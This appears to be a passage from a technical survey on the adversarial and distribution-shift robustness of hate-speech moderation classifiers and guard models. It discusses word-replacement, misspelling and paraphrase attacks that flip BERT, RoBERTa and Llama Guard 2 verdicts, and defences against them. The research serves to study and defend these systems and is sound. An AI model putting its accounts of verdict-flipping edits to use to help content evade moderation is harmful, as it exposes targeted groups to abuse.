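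Both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations lowered accuracy when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core one, which agrees with Moayeri and colleagues. When the correlation was moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations raised accuracy across a wide range of separabilities. They also raised it when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. The $\ell_2$ perturbations did not consistently raise accuracy.

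Suppose the core and spurious features have the same spread, but the core feature is easier to separate because it averages 2 or $-2$, while the spurious feature averages 0.5 or $-0.5$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that moves each feature by 0.1 towards the wrong side reduces the core average by 5% and the spurious average by 20%, so a classifier trained on the perturbed data uses the spurious feature less. If the averages were swapped, the spurious feature would be easier to separate and the percentages would be reversed.

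The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Moayeri and colleagues had already limited their $\ell_\infty$ result to spurious features with a large scale. They also noticed that $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in a few models, which their theory did not explain. Wang and colleagues looked mainly at small perturbations, where such gains are easier to find. But Wang and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from equations and artificial data with two features. Their experiments that perturbed the data at every training step gave the same pattern. They have not tested real images or text, partly because separability is hard to measure in such data.

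It is also unclear which of their conditions moderation would meet. Correlations in comments are often moderate, which favours a gain. In CivilComments, for instance, most comments that mention homosexual people are harmless, so the mention predicts the label far less reliably than the backgrounds in Waterbirds do. But a classifier can recognise the name of a group from a single word, while a verbal attack may take thousands of forms. The spurious feature is therefore probably easier to separate, which favours a loss.

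### From images and linear models to text

An adversary editing text has to replace, add or remove whole characters or words, so no edit is equivalent to making a pixel slightly brighter. Even a replacement that looks minor can alter the meaning. The general definitions still apply because $\Delta(x)$ can be any set of allowed edits, but the theorems about $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits don't apply directly because those limits restrict the size of numerical changes.

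Some evidence suggests that text classifiers also use non-robust features. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) adds a layer to BERT that restricts how much information about the text reaches the final classifier. The training loss rewards correct predictions and penalises the amount of information kept. On IMDB film reviews, one word-replacement attack cut standard BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 0.8%. With the new layer, accuracy under the same attack was 52.2%, and accuracy on untouched reviews was still 91.5%. Standard BERT was therefore using some information it didn't need to classify untouched reviews accurately. But the paper does not identify which features the layer removed, and the loss does not specifically discourage spurious features that predict the label well, so a moderation classifier trained this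 way could keep using a post's topic as easily as a threat in it.

The mechanism behind Moayeri and colleagues' theorem has a closer parallel in text. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) analysed a linear model in which a hidden common cause makes a spurious feature correlate with a core one. If the core feature is measured exactly, the spurious feature gets no weight. If random noise obscures the core feature, some weight moves to the spurious one. With every coefficient and variance set to 1, the core feature's weight falls from 1 to 0.6 and the spurious feature's rises from 0 to 0.2. An adversary who tampers with the core feature also makes it less reliable, although random noise is a milder problem than a deliberate attack.

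They tested the idea on film reviews in which people had marked the words that justified each label. A simple classifier scored 87.8% on other film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they replaced the marked words in the training data with random ones, accuracy fell by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. The classifier had evidently learned to use words that happen to predict opinions of films but not of businesses. When they replaced the unmarked words instead, accuracy fell by about 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% on Yelp. So making core features unreliable during training increases reliance on spurious ones in text, at least when the damage is this severe.

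Training a model against word replacements can also make it miss changes in meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish "fickle" mistakes, in which a model changes its prediction although the meaning is the same, from "obstinate" mistakes, in which it keeps its prediction although the meaning has changed. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to ignore synonym replacements. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

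| Model and training | Synonym attacks (meaning kept) | Antonym attacks (meaning changed) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, trained on synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, standard | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on synonyms | 10.0% | 67.2% |

The models had learned to ignore some changes that matter. The method treated words as synonyms if they had similar numerical representations, but words that merely occur in similar contexts can also have similar representations. The researchers avoided the trade-off by also training BERT to keep the representations of sentences with antonyms apart. Synonym attacks then succeeded 25.7% of the time and antonym attacks 34.3%, both lower than after standard training. Chen and colleagues also tried Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, but attacks that added toxic words already succeeded almost every time, so they could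 not measure a trade-off and left those results out.

Whether text classifiers face the trade-off that Moayeri and colleagues describe probably depends on the allowed set. In the film review attacks, the adversary could change at most 15% of the words. A classifier that relies on more words then forces the adversary to spread a limited number of changes among them, much as under an $\ell_1$ limit, which could favour the use of spurious words. In Chen and colleagues' synonym attacks, the adversary could change every word, which is closer to an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Additional words then help only if they are harder to replace than the core ones. Names of groups and topics might well be harder to replace, since "Muslims" has few synonyms and "idiot" has many.

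The two kinds of robustness seem to remain distinct in larger models. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested methods designed to protect language models against either adversarial changes or unfamiliar data on both problems. Improvements in one kind of robustness carried over to the other only to a limited extent. This is a weaker finding than a trade-off, in which improving one kind reduces the other. A developer could check a moderation classifier for a trade-off by removing identity terms from harmless comments, as in *UNMASK*, and comparing how far the scores fall before and after adversarial training.

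## What meaning-preserving changes reveal

An edit that preserves a post's meaning normally leaves the correct verdict unchanged. A developer can therefore make such edits to posts that a moderation classifier has already judged and count how many verdicts change. The count can mislead, because an edit intended to preserve meaning may alter it, and some systems give different verdicts on identical input.

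### The allowed set

The allowed set $\Delta(x)$ contains every change that a test may make to an item $x$. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes four kinds of limit for text. The edited text may have to keep its meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, differ from the original by only a few characters, or look unedited to a reader. A test need not apply all four. People who want to read a hateful post may not mind odd spelling, so a test of evasion can allow it.

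An edit can preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. Under a rule against swearing, replacing a swear word with a polite synonym preserves the meaning but removes the violation. For moderation, the set of allowed edits should therefore include only those that don't change the correct label under the rule.

For images, researchers can require a minimum similarity score between the altered image and the original. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple changes that left the content recognisable changed some verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" at all three commercial services they tested.

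### Why people have to check the meaning

Tools that generate edits usually check the meaning automatically, by converting both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. Morris and colleagues tested two well-known word-replacement attacks that work this way. They asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). When the researchers tightened one attack's limits to match human judgment, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so much of the apparent vulnerability had come from edits that readers would not accept.

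Attacks can be even less likely to preserve meaning when the classifier is hard to fool. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), people checked a sample of the altered texts and found that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts came from attacks on a model that had already undergone adversarial training, which may have forced more drastic edits.

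Automatic checks can also be too strict. In *perturber* (2026), an automatic judge often marked character-level edits as changing a text's meaning when a reader would still understand it.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses a check that suits moderation well. People label the altered text, and the researchers compare these labels with those of the original text. People also label unaltered texts, which shows how often they disagree with the dataset anyway. Such checks need a reasonable sample. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that for all but one type of attack, 70% to 100% of altered posts remained equally hateful, but this comes from a subset of ten. If seven of ten posts keep their meaning, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

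### The flip rate and its control

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes after an edit. For $n$ items $x_i$ with edited versions $x_i'$ and a classifier $f$, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The control, $F_0$, is the same calculation when the developer submits each item again without editing it. The difference $F - F_0$ estimates how many flips the edits caused.

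A small classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same score every time, so its control is close to zero. Language models can vary more. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites tests in which language models used as judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If a model repeats only 70% of its verdicts, a flip rate of 30% after an edit is no evidence that the edit had any effect.

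Flips on resubmission tend to occur near the threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, the commercial model mentioned earlier, five times on the same grading task. Only 2.9% of items changed verdict at least once, and all of these items had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. More submissions give an item more chances to flip, so if a test tries ten rewrites of each post and counts any flip, the developer should also resubmit the original ten times as a control.

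Stable accuracy can't replace this control. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran moderation systems five times on the same items and found a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.74 percentage points. But accuracy can stay the same while some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

An overall flip rate can hide large differences between inputs. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased inputs for six guard models and grouped the results by original score. Confidently "safe" verdicts flipped less than 1% of the time, but confidently "unsafe" ones flipped 36% to 75% of the time. Newer guard models seem steadier. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording in English changed verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the models' own noise did.

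Developers should also report flips in each direction separately. A change from flagged to not flagged lets a violation through, while the opposite change penalises someone who has broken no rule. Neither rate measures accuracy, since a classifier that never flags anything has a flip rate of zero.

### From a flip to a feature

The argument that a flip reveals reliance has four premises:

1. The edit left the correct verdict unchanged.
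2. The classifier's verdict changed.
3. Verdicts change more often after such edits than after resubmission.
4. Nothing else that affects the verdict changed, such as the vendor's model or the threshold.

If all four hold, the classifier relied on something that the edit altered.

Suppose a developer edits 1,000 posts and 120 verdicts flip, while resubmitting the posts unedited flips 2%. The raw difference is 10 percentage points. Reviewers then find that 70 of the edits changed the correct verdict, and that 60 of those verdicts had flipped. Among the 930 valid edits, 60 verdicts flipped, or 6.5%. Subtracting the 2% resubmission rate leaves about 4.5 points, less than half the original estimate.

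That figure describes the whole group of posts, so to find out whether a particular flip was noise, the developer has to submit both versions of that post several times. Comparing the scores also helps, because a fall from 0.81 to 0.79 crosses a threshold of 0.80 but shows that the classifier relied only slightly on whatever changed.

A flip does not identify the feature that caused it, because one edit can change several features. A misspelling changes a word, but it may also change the text's length and how the classifier splits it into pieces. A flip also does not show that the feature was spurious, since it may be a core feature that is easy to change, such as the exact spelling of a threat. Identifying the feature requires narrower edits, such as HateCheck's paired sentences or the removals in *UNMASK*.

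Even if no verdict flips, the classifier may still rely on spurious features that the allowed edits cannot alter, such as a post's topic. The developer may also have missed an allowed edit that would have flipped a verdict.

### Switching off attention heads

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of classifiers that make them vulnerable. Each layer of BERT and RoBERTa contains several attention heads, which pass information between words. Setting a head's output to zero shows how much the classifier's predictions depend on that head.

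The researchers studied classifiers trained on two datasets. Jigsaw contains human-written comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 8% of them toxic. ToxiGen contains statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic. An automated attack with access to each classifier's internals replaced words until the classification changed. In a later revision of the paper, the researchers used half of the altered texts to find the most vulnerable attention heads, then switched those heads off and tested the classifier on the other half.

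They compared this defence with a form of adversarial training that shifts the numerical representations of words in the direction that most increases the loss. The table shows the percentage of texts each classifier judged correctly, except for the last row, which shows a drop in percentage points. The adversarial training figures come from the best of ten passes through the training data.

| | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
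|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered texts, no defence | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Altered texts, one head off | 50.9 | 71.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| Altered texts, five heads off | 84.7 | 77.0 | 33.4 | 39.7 |
| Altered texts, adversarial training | 42.7 | 69.0 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Unaltered texts, adversarial training | 95.0 | 94.9 | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Accuracy lost on unaltered texts, two heads off, half of texts toxic | 9.6 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

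The scores in the first row are near zero because the researchers kept only the altered texts that had fooled the undefended classifier. For BERT on Jigsaw, 5,026 of 7,400 attacks succeeded, so the test leaves out the roughly one third that failed. Almost any change to the classifier would raise a score that starts near zero, so the gains look larger than they would across all attacks.

### Which errors the defence corrected

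A more serious problem with the Jigsaw results is that only about a tenth of the altered texts were toxic comments that the classifier failed to flag. The rest were harmless comments that the attack caused it to flag, which is the opposite of what someone evading moderation wants.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested the defence on sets in which the share of toxic texts, $r$, ranged from 10% to 90%. Accuracy on a mixed set is a weighted average, so the total change in accuracy is

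$$\Delta(r) = r\,\Delta_{\text{toxic}} + (1-r)\,\Delta_{\text{harmless}}.$$

With two heads turned off, the measured changes lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to $r = 0$ and $r = 1$ gives an estimate of the effect on each kind of text, in percentage points.

| | Altered harmless texts | Altered toxic texts | Unaltered toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | +74 | 0 | −21 |
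| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | +97 | 0 | −41 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +34 | +13 | −2 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +26 | +40 | +1 |

On Jigsaw, the defence apparently caught none of the toxic comments that had evaded detection, and it made the classifier miss many more unaltered ones. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the vulnerable heads mainly contribute to toxic verdicts. Switching them off makes the classifier flag fewer comments, which corrects false flags. On the natural mix of comments, switching off the most vulnerable head lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, because toxic comments are rare. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy could easily overlook the increase in missed toxic comments.

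On ToxiGen, the defence did catch some altered toxic statements, and it cost little on unaltered ones.

### Why the best defence differed

Suppressing one head worked better than adversarial training on Jigsaw but worse on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this difference to where the vulnerability lies. On Jigsaw, much of it comes from one head in each classifier, so suppressing that head has a large effect. They argue that the same head also dominates the changes made during adversarial training, which makes the training unstable. RoBERTa's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments fell from 69.0% after one pass through the training data to 12.4% after two, and BERT's fell from 42.7% after three passes to 10.9% after four.

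On ToxiGen, the vulnerability is spread over more heads, so removing one helps less, and adversarial training is more stable. The difference between the defences nearly disappears when five heads are removed.

The share of altered texts that are toxic probably matters too. A defence that makes a classifier flag fewer texts will do well on the Jigsaw set, where about nine in ten altered texts are harmless. It would gain less on ToxiGen, where about 45% of RoBERTa's altered texts were toxic.

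The location of the vulnerable heads is also uncertain. On Jigsaw, the original version of the paper identified heads in the first two layers, and suppressing them raised accuracy on altered comments by 8 to 9 points. The revision identifies heads in layer 9 of BERT and layer 6 of RoBERTa.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga checked meaning with an automatic similarity score instead of human readers. In the original version, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of ToxiGen texts and 53.5% of Jigsaw texts, but only 19% and 54% of those successes, respectively, passed the similarity cut-off. The attack therefore succeeded with a passing edit on about 19% of all ToxiGen texts and 29% of all Jigsaw texts. With this check, ToxiGen looks less vulnerable than Jigsaw instead of far more vulnerable, although a search restricted to similar texts from the start might have found more successful edits.

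### Llama Guard 2

The revision also tests Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. A direct attack succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. On 1,000 successfully altered texts, switching off one attention head in one of the earliest layers raised accuracy from 3.3% to 40.6%. Switching off four more raised it only to 43.5%.

That head is not among the ten that mattered most for unaltered texts, which suggests that removing it would do little harm. But Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not report the model's accuracy on unaltered texts with the head removed, and the Jigsaw results show why that figure is needed. They also used the same altered texts to choose the head and to measure its effect, whereas for BERT and RoBERTa they had kept a separate half for testing.

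Texts altered to fool BERT or RoBERTa changed Llama Guard 2's verdict from right to wrong for only 2% to 3% of the Jigsaw texts and 8% to 15% of the ToxiGen texts. The low Jigsaw figure is weak evidence of robustness, because Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of toxic Jigsaw comments before they were altered. Its list of harms doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. Among toxic ToxiGen statements, which fit its hate category better, the figure was 31% to 42%.

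### Training on altered text

Data augmentation adds altered posts to the training data with their original labels, so, like adversarial training, it depends on the edits preserving the correct label. Morris and colleagues found that training a model on the output of one word-replacement attack lowered its accuracy, while training on the output of the stricter version did not.

Such training may also fail to protect against other kinds of edit. Tiwari, Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection via Mitigating Spurious Correlations*, compared existing methods with their own on posts that each contained at least one word from a list of 446 hateful and 126 other words. They altered only the listed words, by misspelling them or replacing them with random words from the same list. The table shows accuracy.

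| Training | Unaltered | Words replaced | Words misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 90.9% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| Data augmentation (MixADA) | 91.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% |
| Adversarial training (TAVAT) | 91.6% | 67.6% | 72.7% |
| Tiwari and colleagues' method | 87.6% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

Neither augmentation nor adversarial training improved on standard BERT once the listed words had changed.

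### A causal penalty on listed words

Tiwari and colleagues start from a causal diagram. A user's hidden intent influences both the listed words $H$ and the rest of the text $X$, and both influence the label $Y$. A classifier can then learn to react to the listed words and pay little attention to the rest. To measure this dependence, they compare the classifier's prediction for the actual text with its average prediction over other possible words $h'$:

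$$C_{H\to Y} = \sum_{x,h,y} P(x,h,y)\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid x,h)}{\sum_{h'}P(y\mid x,h')\,P(h')}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a hateful post a probability of 0.95 with its original insult, but an average of 0.60 when other listed words replace the insult. That post contributes $\ln(0.95/0.60) \approx 0.46$. If the replacement made no difference, the post would contribute zero. Training minimises cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda C_{H\to Y}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

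The penalty made the classifier much more stable, but the accuracy figures overstate how well it works. Of the 27,368 posts in the dataset, 82.4% are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every post would be 82.4% accurate. The reported precision and recall imply that, on unaltered posts, the new classifier flagged about 41% of the non-hateful ones, compared with 26% for standard BERT. When the listed words had been replaced, both classifiers wrongly flagged about 43% of non-hateful posts, but the new one caught 92% of the posts labelled hateful, compared with 72% for standard BERT. The method therefore helps when users alter the listed words, but it causes more false flags when they don't.

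The replacement test also makes it less certain that a post's meaning stayed the same. Tiwari and colleagues chose random replacements because users sometimes substitute innocent-looking code words for slurs. But a random word from the list may make a hateful post harmless or meaningless. The test still labels the post "hateful", so a classifier that ignores the new word and flags the post is scored as correct, even though the flag may be wrong.

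Tiwari and colleagues treat the link between the listed words and violations as spurious, although a slur aimed at a person is a core feature. A classifier that learns to ignore the slur has to find evidence of the violation elsewhere in the post. The method also requires a list, made in advance, of the words users will change, and Tiwari and colleagues warn that it may perform worse if the list is incomplete.

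### Averaging over rewrites

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, designed a defence that doesn't require knowing the type of edit. A language model rewrites each post several times while preserving its meaning. The classifier scores the original and the rewrites, and the average score determines the verdict. An edit that causes the classifier to score one version wrongly may then have little effect on the average.

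They judge a defence by both its worst and its average result across several attacks. Their main results concern tweets labelled as rumours or non-rumours, and they measure how often an attack turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. The table shows the highest success rate among four attacks, which together edited characters, words and whole sentences.

| Defence | Worst-case attack success |
|---|---|
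| None (BERT) | 75.0% |
| Training on altered texts | 63.4% |
| Language model cleans the text first | 34.5% |
| Average over rewrites, BERT only | 31.9% |
| Average over rewrites, five classifiers | 19.7% |

Having a language model clean the text first works nearly as well as averaging, so most of the improvement with a single classifier comes from rewriting the text.

The complete system also learns how much weight to give each classifier and rewrite, and it trains on three of the attacks. The fourth attack, which was not used in training, had a success rate of 13.2%. The rate was 15.4% against the best competing method when Chai and colleagues gave it the same five classifiers and the other components it lacked. The final design is therefore a fairly small improvement over existing methods with similar resources. With five rewrites and five classifiers, each post requires 30 predictions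 in addition to the rewriting.

Chai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability of a correct verdict. For $N$ rewrites whose scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a threshold $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}, \qquad \delta = |\mu - \varepsilon|.$$

If $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.2, five rewrites guarantee at least 83% and nineteen guarantee at least 95%. The proof assumes the scores are independent, which is doubtful when one language model writes all the versions and one classifier scores them.

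Averaging a classifier's scores across rewrites of a comment also assumes that the average is on the correct side of the threshold. This assumption fails when the classifier relies on a spurious feature that the rewrites preserve. If the classifier flags harmless comments because they mention Muslims, every faithful rewrite will mention Muslims too, and averaging will only make the false flag more consistent.

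## What distribution shift reveals

Moving a classifier to a forum where a post's topic is unrelated to abuse can reveal whether it relies on topic, which meaning-preserving edits can't do. The move creates a distribution shift, a difference between the classifier's training data and the items it judges in use. Accuracy can fall after a shift because the classifier relies on spurious features, because the new posts are harder, or because the new labels follow a different rule, though researchers often treat the fall as a sign of spurious features.

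### Four kinds of shift

Let $X$ be a post, $Y$ its correct label and $S$ a cue such as a word.

The mix of posts, $P(X)$, can change while each post would still get the same label. An election, for example, may bring more sarcasm about politicians. The prevalence of violations, $P(Y)$, can change while violations and harmless posts each look the same as before. This happens if the same kinds of abuse become twice as common. The link between a cue and the label, $P(Y \mid S)$, can also change while the rule stays the same. "Snowflake" became a better predictor of insults once people began to use it as one.

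The rule shifts when the same post gets a different label, for example because a platform starts to allow insults against politicians. The rule can also shift without a change to the written policy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that annotators' judgments of abusive language change between labelling sessions.

These shifts often happen together, and one can look like another. For example, a difference in which posts count as hateful can look like a difference in prevalence. Among the English datasets listed in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), the hateful share ranges from 12% to 59%. The 59% figure is for HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, and it counts merely offensive posts as hateful. Paschalides and colleagues counted those posts as non-hateful, and 31% of their HateXplain test set was labeled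 hateful.

The comments from the earlier worked example show how each shift affects a classifier. Of 10,000 comments, 1,000 named a religion, and 600 of those were toxic. So were 900 of the other 9,000. Suppose that one classifier flags every comment that names the religion. Another looks for attacks, catches 90% of plain attacks and 50% of sarcastic ones, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments. A quarter of the attacks are sarcastic, so it catches 80% overall. For a classifier that only answers yes or no,

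$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}).$$

| Change | AUC, attack classifier | AUC, name classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Mix: three quarters of attacks are sarcastic | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Prevalence: half as many violations | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Link: 15% of comments are toxic with or without the name | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Rule: only the 600 attacks that name the religion are violations | 0.84 | 0.98 |

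Only changing the link between names and violations reveals that the name classifier relies on a spurious feature. Its score falls to chance, while the attack classifier keeps its score. More sarcasm lowers the attack classifier's score even though that classifier uses no spurious feature. Halving the number of violations lowers the precision of both classifiers but leaves their AUC unchanged. The new rule makes the attack classifier look worse and the name classifier look nearly perfect, because the name is now a core feature.

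Careful sampling can remove some of these explanations. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) studied what happens when the targeted groups change. It resampled the data so that every set was 30% hateful, which kept prevalence from affecting the comparison.

### Six transfers between datasets

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, measured how well classifiers transfer between three English datasets: the Davidson tweets, HatEval (tweets about women and immigrants) and HateXplain. They trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on the other two, for six transfers in total. They then tried several ways of adapting BERT to the new dataset, some of which used LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. LLaMA-3 answered ten differently worded questions about whether each post was hate speech, and the average of its ten probabilities was its score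 for the post.

| Method | Human labels from the new dataset | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on another dataset | 0 | 0.672 |
| BERT, retrained on its own confident verdicts | 0 | 0.647 |
| LLaMA-3, prompted | 0 | 0.874 |
| BERT, retrained on LLaMA-3's confident verdicts | 0 | 0.861 |
| BERT, retrained on human labels | 2,000 | 0.891 |
| BERT, retrained on LLaMA-3's verdicts and human labels | 2,000 | 0.914 |

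An AUC of 0.672 is poor, since guessing scores 0.5. Prevalence and badly placed thresholds can't explain the low score, because AUC depends on neither. BERT was large enough for the task, since it scored 0.891 after training on 2,000 labels from the new dataset. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to the old dataset. Retraining BERT on its own predictions made it slightly worse on average, presumably because those predictions included its mistakes.

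The 0.914 average is a little optimistic because the researchers picked the best combination for each transfer after seeing the test results. The best single method reached 0.906. LLaMA-3's labels helped most when human labels were scarce. With 200 randomly chosen human labels, BERT scored 0.865 when also trained on LLaMA-3's labels and 0.765 without them. With 2,000 human labels, the gap was only 0.008.

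These results don't show why BERT transferred badly, because it learns new topics, new cues and a new rule from the new labels all at once. The rule clearly differs in at least one case, between Davidson and HateXplain. In the researchers' version of Davidson, 69.8% of the "hate" tweets are ones that most annotators had called offensive rather than hateful, while their version of HateXplain leaves out posts that most annotators called offensive. BERT trained on HateXplain and tested on Davidson had the lowest score of the six transfers, 0.612. LLaMA-3 did best on Davidson, at 0.945, and several of its ten questions were about "offensive or hateful" language, which suits that dataset's broad label.

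### The hashtags in HatEval

HatEval provides a cleaner test because its official training and test sets share one definition of hate. Shubeli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labeled hateful at different rates in the two sets. If 80% of tweets with some hashtag were labeled hateful in the training set but only 40% in the test set, a classifier that relied on the hashtag would make many mistakes on the test set.

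For their main results, the researchers avoided this problem by taking both training and test tweets from the official training set. They then repeated the test on the official test set. Both BERT models in the table were trained on LLaMA-3's classifications and 2,000 human labels from HatEval.

| | AUC, tweets from the training set | AUC, official test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, prompted | 0.799 | 0.763 |
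| BERT, first trained on Davidson | 0.871 | 0.657 |
| BERT, first trained on HateXplain | 0.865 | 0.683 |

LLaMA-3 had not been fine-tuned on HatEval's labels, so its small drop in AUC suggests that the official test tweets are only slightly harder. BERT's AUC dropped by about 0.2, and most of that probably comes from cues it had learned from the training labels. The researchers do not report a test with the hashtags removed, so the hashtags' share of the drop is unknown. A developer who had tested only on tweets from the training set would have concluded that BERT was better than LLaMA-3, although it was clearly worse on the official test set.

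### Changes over time

Words can acquire a hateful meaning and keep their old one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) searched for such words by comparing dictionary definitions, American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They narrowed more than 21,000 candidates to 19 words, including "snowflake", "curry" and "karen". *HALTT* is a word list and doesn't test classifiers, but a classifier trained before such a change would tend to miss the new insult, while one trained mostly on the insult might flag the word "curry" in a recipe. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, the opposite of reclaimed slurs. The researchers attribute this partly to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed slurs.

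*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray et al., 2025) tested how models cope with new words, using 341 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair contained a word coined or given a new meaning in recent years, and the other contained an older equivalent. Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. The paired sentences were meant to have the same meaning, so most of these differences should be due to the change of word, though some may be noise in the models' outputs.

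The same study tested the models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, mostly because hateful posts became rarer in the sample rather than because the model struggled with newer language. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, got no hateful post right in any year and apparently flagged almost nothing, so its scores on harmless posts can be used to estimate the share of hateful posts, which was about 50% in 2017 and 29% in 2022. If GPT-4o had caught the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones in both years, this change alone would have lowered its F1 score to about 0.64.

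The Persian dataset *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) offers a better control. It contains 1,000 tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022, and three annotators labelled all of them under one guideline. A model trained on a separate set of tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 score of 88.4 on tweets from 2022 but only 57.9 on tweets from 2013. The paper also tests a model trained on *ParsHate* tweets from all ten years, and GPT-5 with no extra training. The table averages the yearly F1 scores.

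| Model | 2013–2017 | 2018–2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tweets from 2020–2023 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 19.9 |
| Trained on all years | 72.8 | 84.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 57.8 | 77.8 | 20.0 |

The model trained on all years still did 12 points worse on early tweets, even though its training data included plenty of them. The age of the training data can therefore explain only about 8 of the 20 points that the first model lost. The early tweets use a more varied vocabulary, partly because they mention more names, and they contain less hate, which also affects F1.

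*ParsHate* also shows how much the mix of explicit and implicit hate can matter. The model trained on all years scored about 84 on explicit hate but 4.4 on implicit hate, such as sarcasm or a historical allusion. Only 7% of the hateful tweets were implicit. If users switched to implicit hate, the model's score would fall sharply even if every cue it used kept its meaning.

### Other languages and machine-written text

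*When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) trained a separate LLaMA-3 model on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every model on all 14. The English model had a macro-F1 score of 96% on English, 78% on French, 74% on Spanish and 69% on German. The Chinese model scored only 38% on Arabic. But models can transfer well even between distant languages. The Indonesian model scored 79% on Persian, about the same as the model trained on Persian.

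Similarity between languages was the best predictor of successful transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.46, followed by overlap in the years of collection at 0.35. Most of the variation remains unexplained. The researchers read individual examples and found that explicit abuse transferred well but culturally specific abuse did not. The Spanish model recognised crude insults against feminists in Chinese but missed a remark that used an emperor's downfall to belittle women. That error comes from missing knowledge, so it is not evidence of a spurious feature.

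Dialect is harder to assess. Shubeli and colleagues warn that false flags may fall disproportionately on dialect speakers, but neither they nor the other recent studies here measured this. The main evidence is still older work on African American English, in which the labels themselves were biased.

Machine-written hate speech can test how well classifiers trained on human writing handle distribution shift. *HateBench* (2025) is a test set of such text covering 34 identity groups. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared existing detectors on *HateBench* and three sets of human-written posts. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores on *HateBench*, the Davidson tweets and MHS (comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter).

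| Detector | Machine-written (*HateBench*) | Human-written (Davidson) | Human-written (MHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 75.4 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 |
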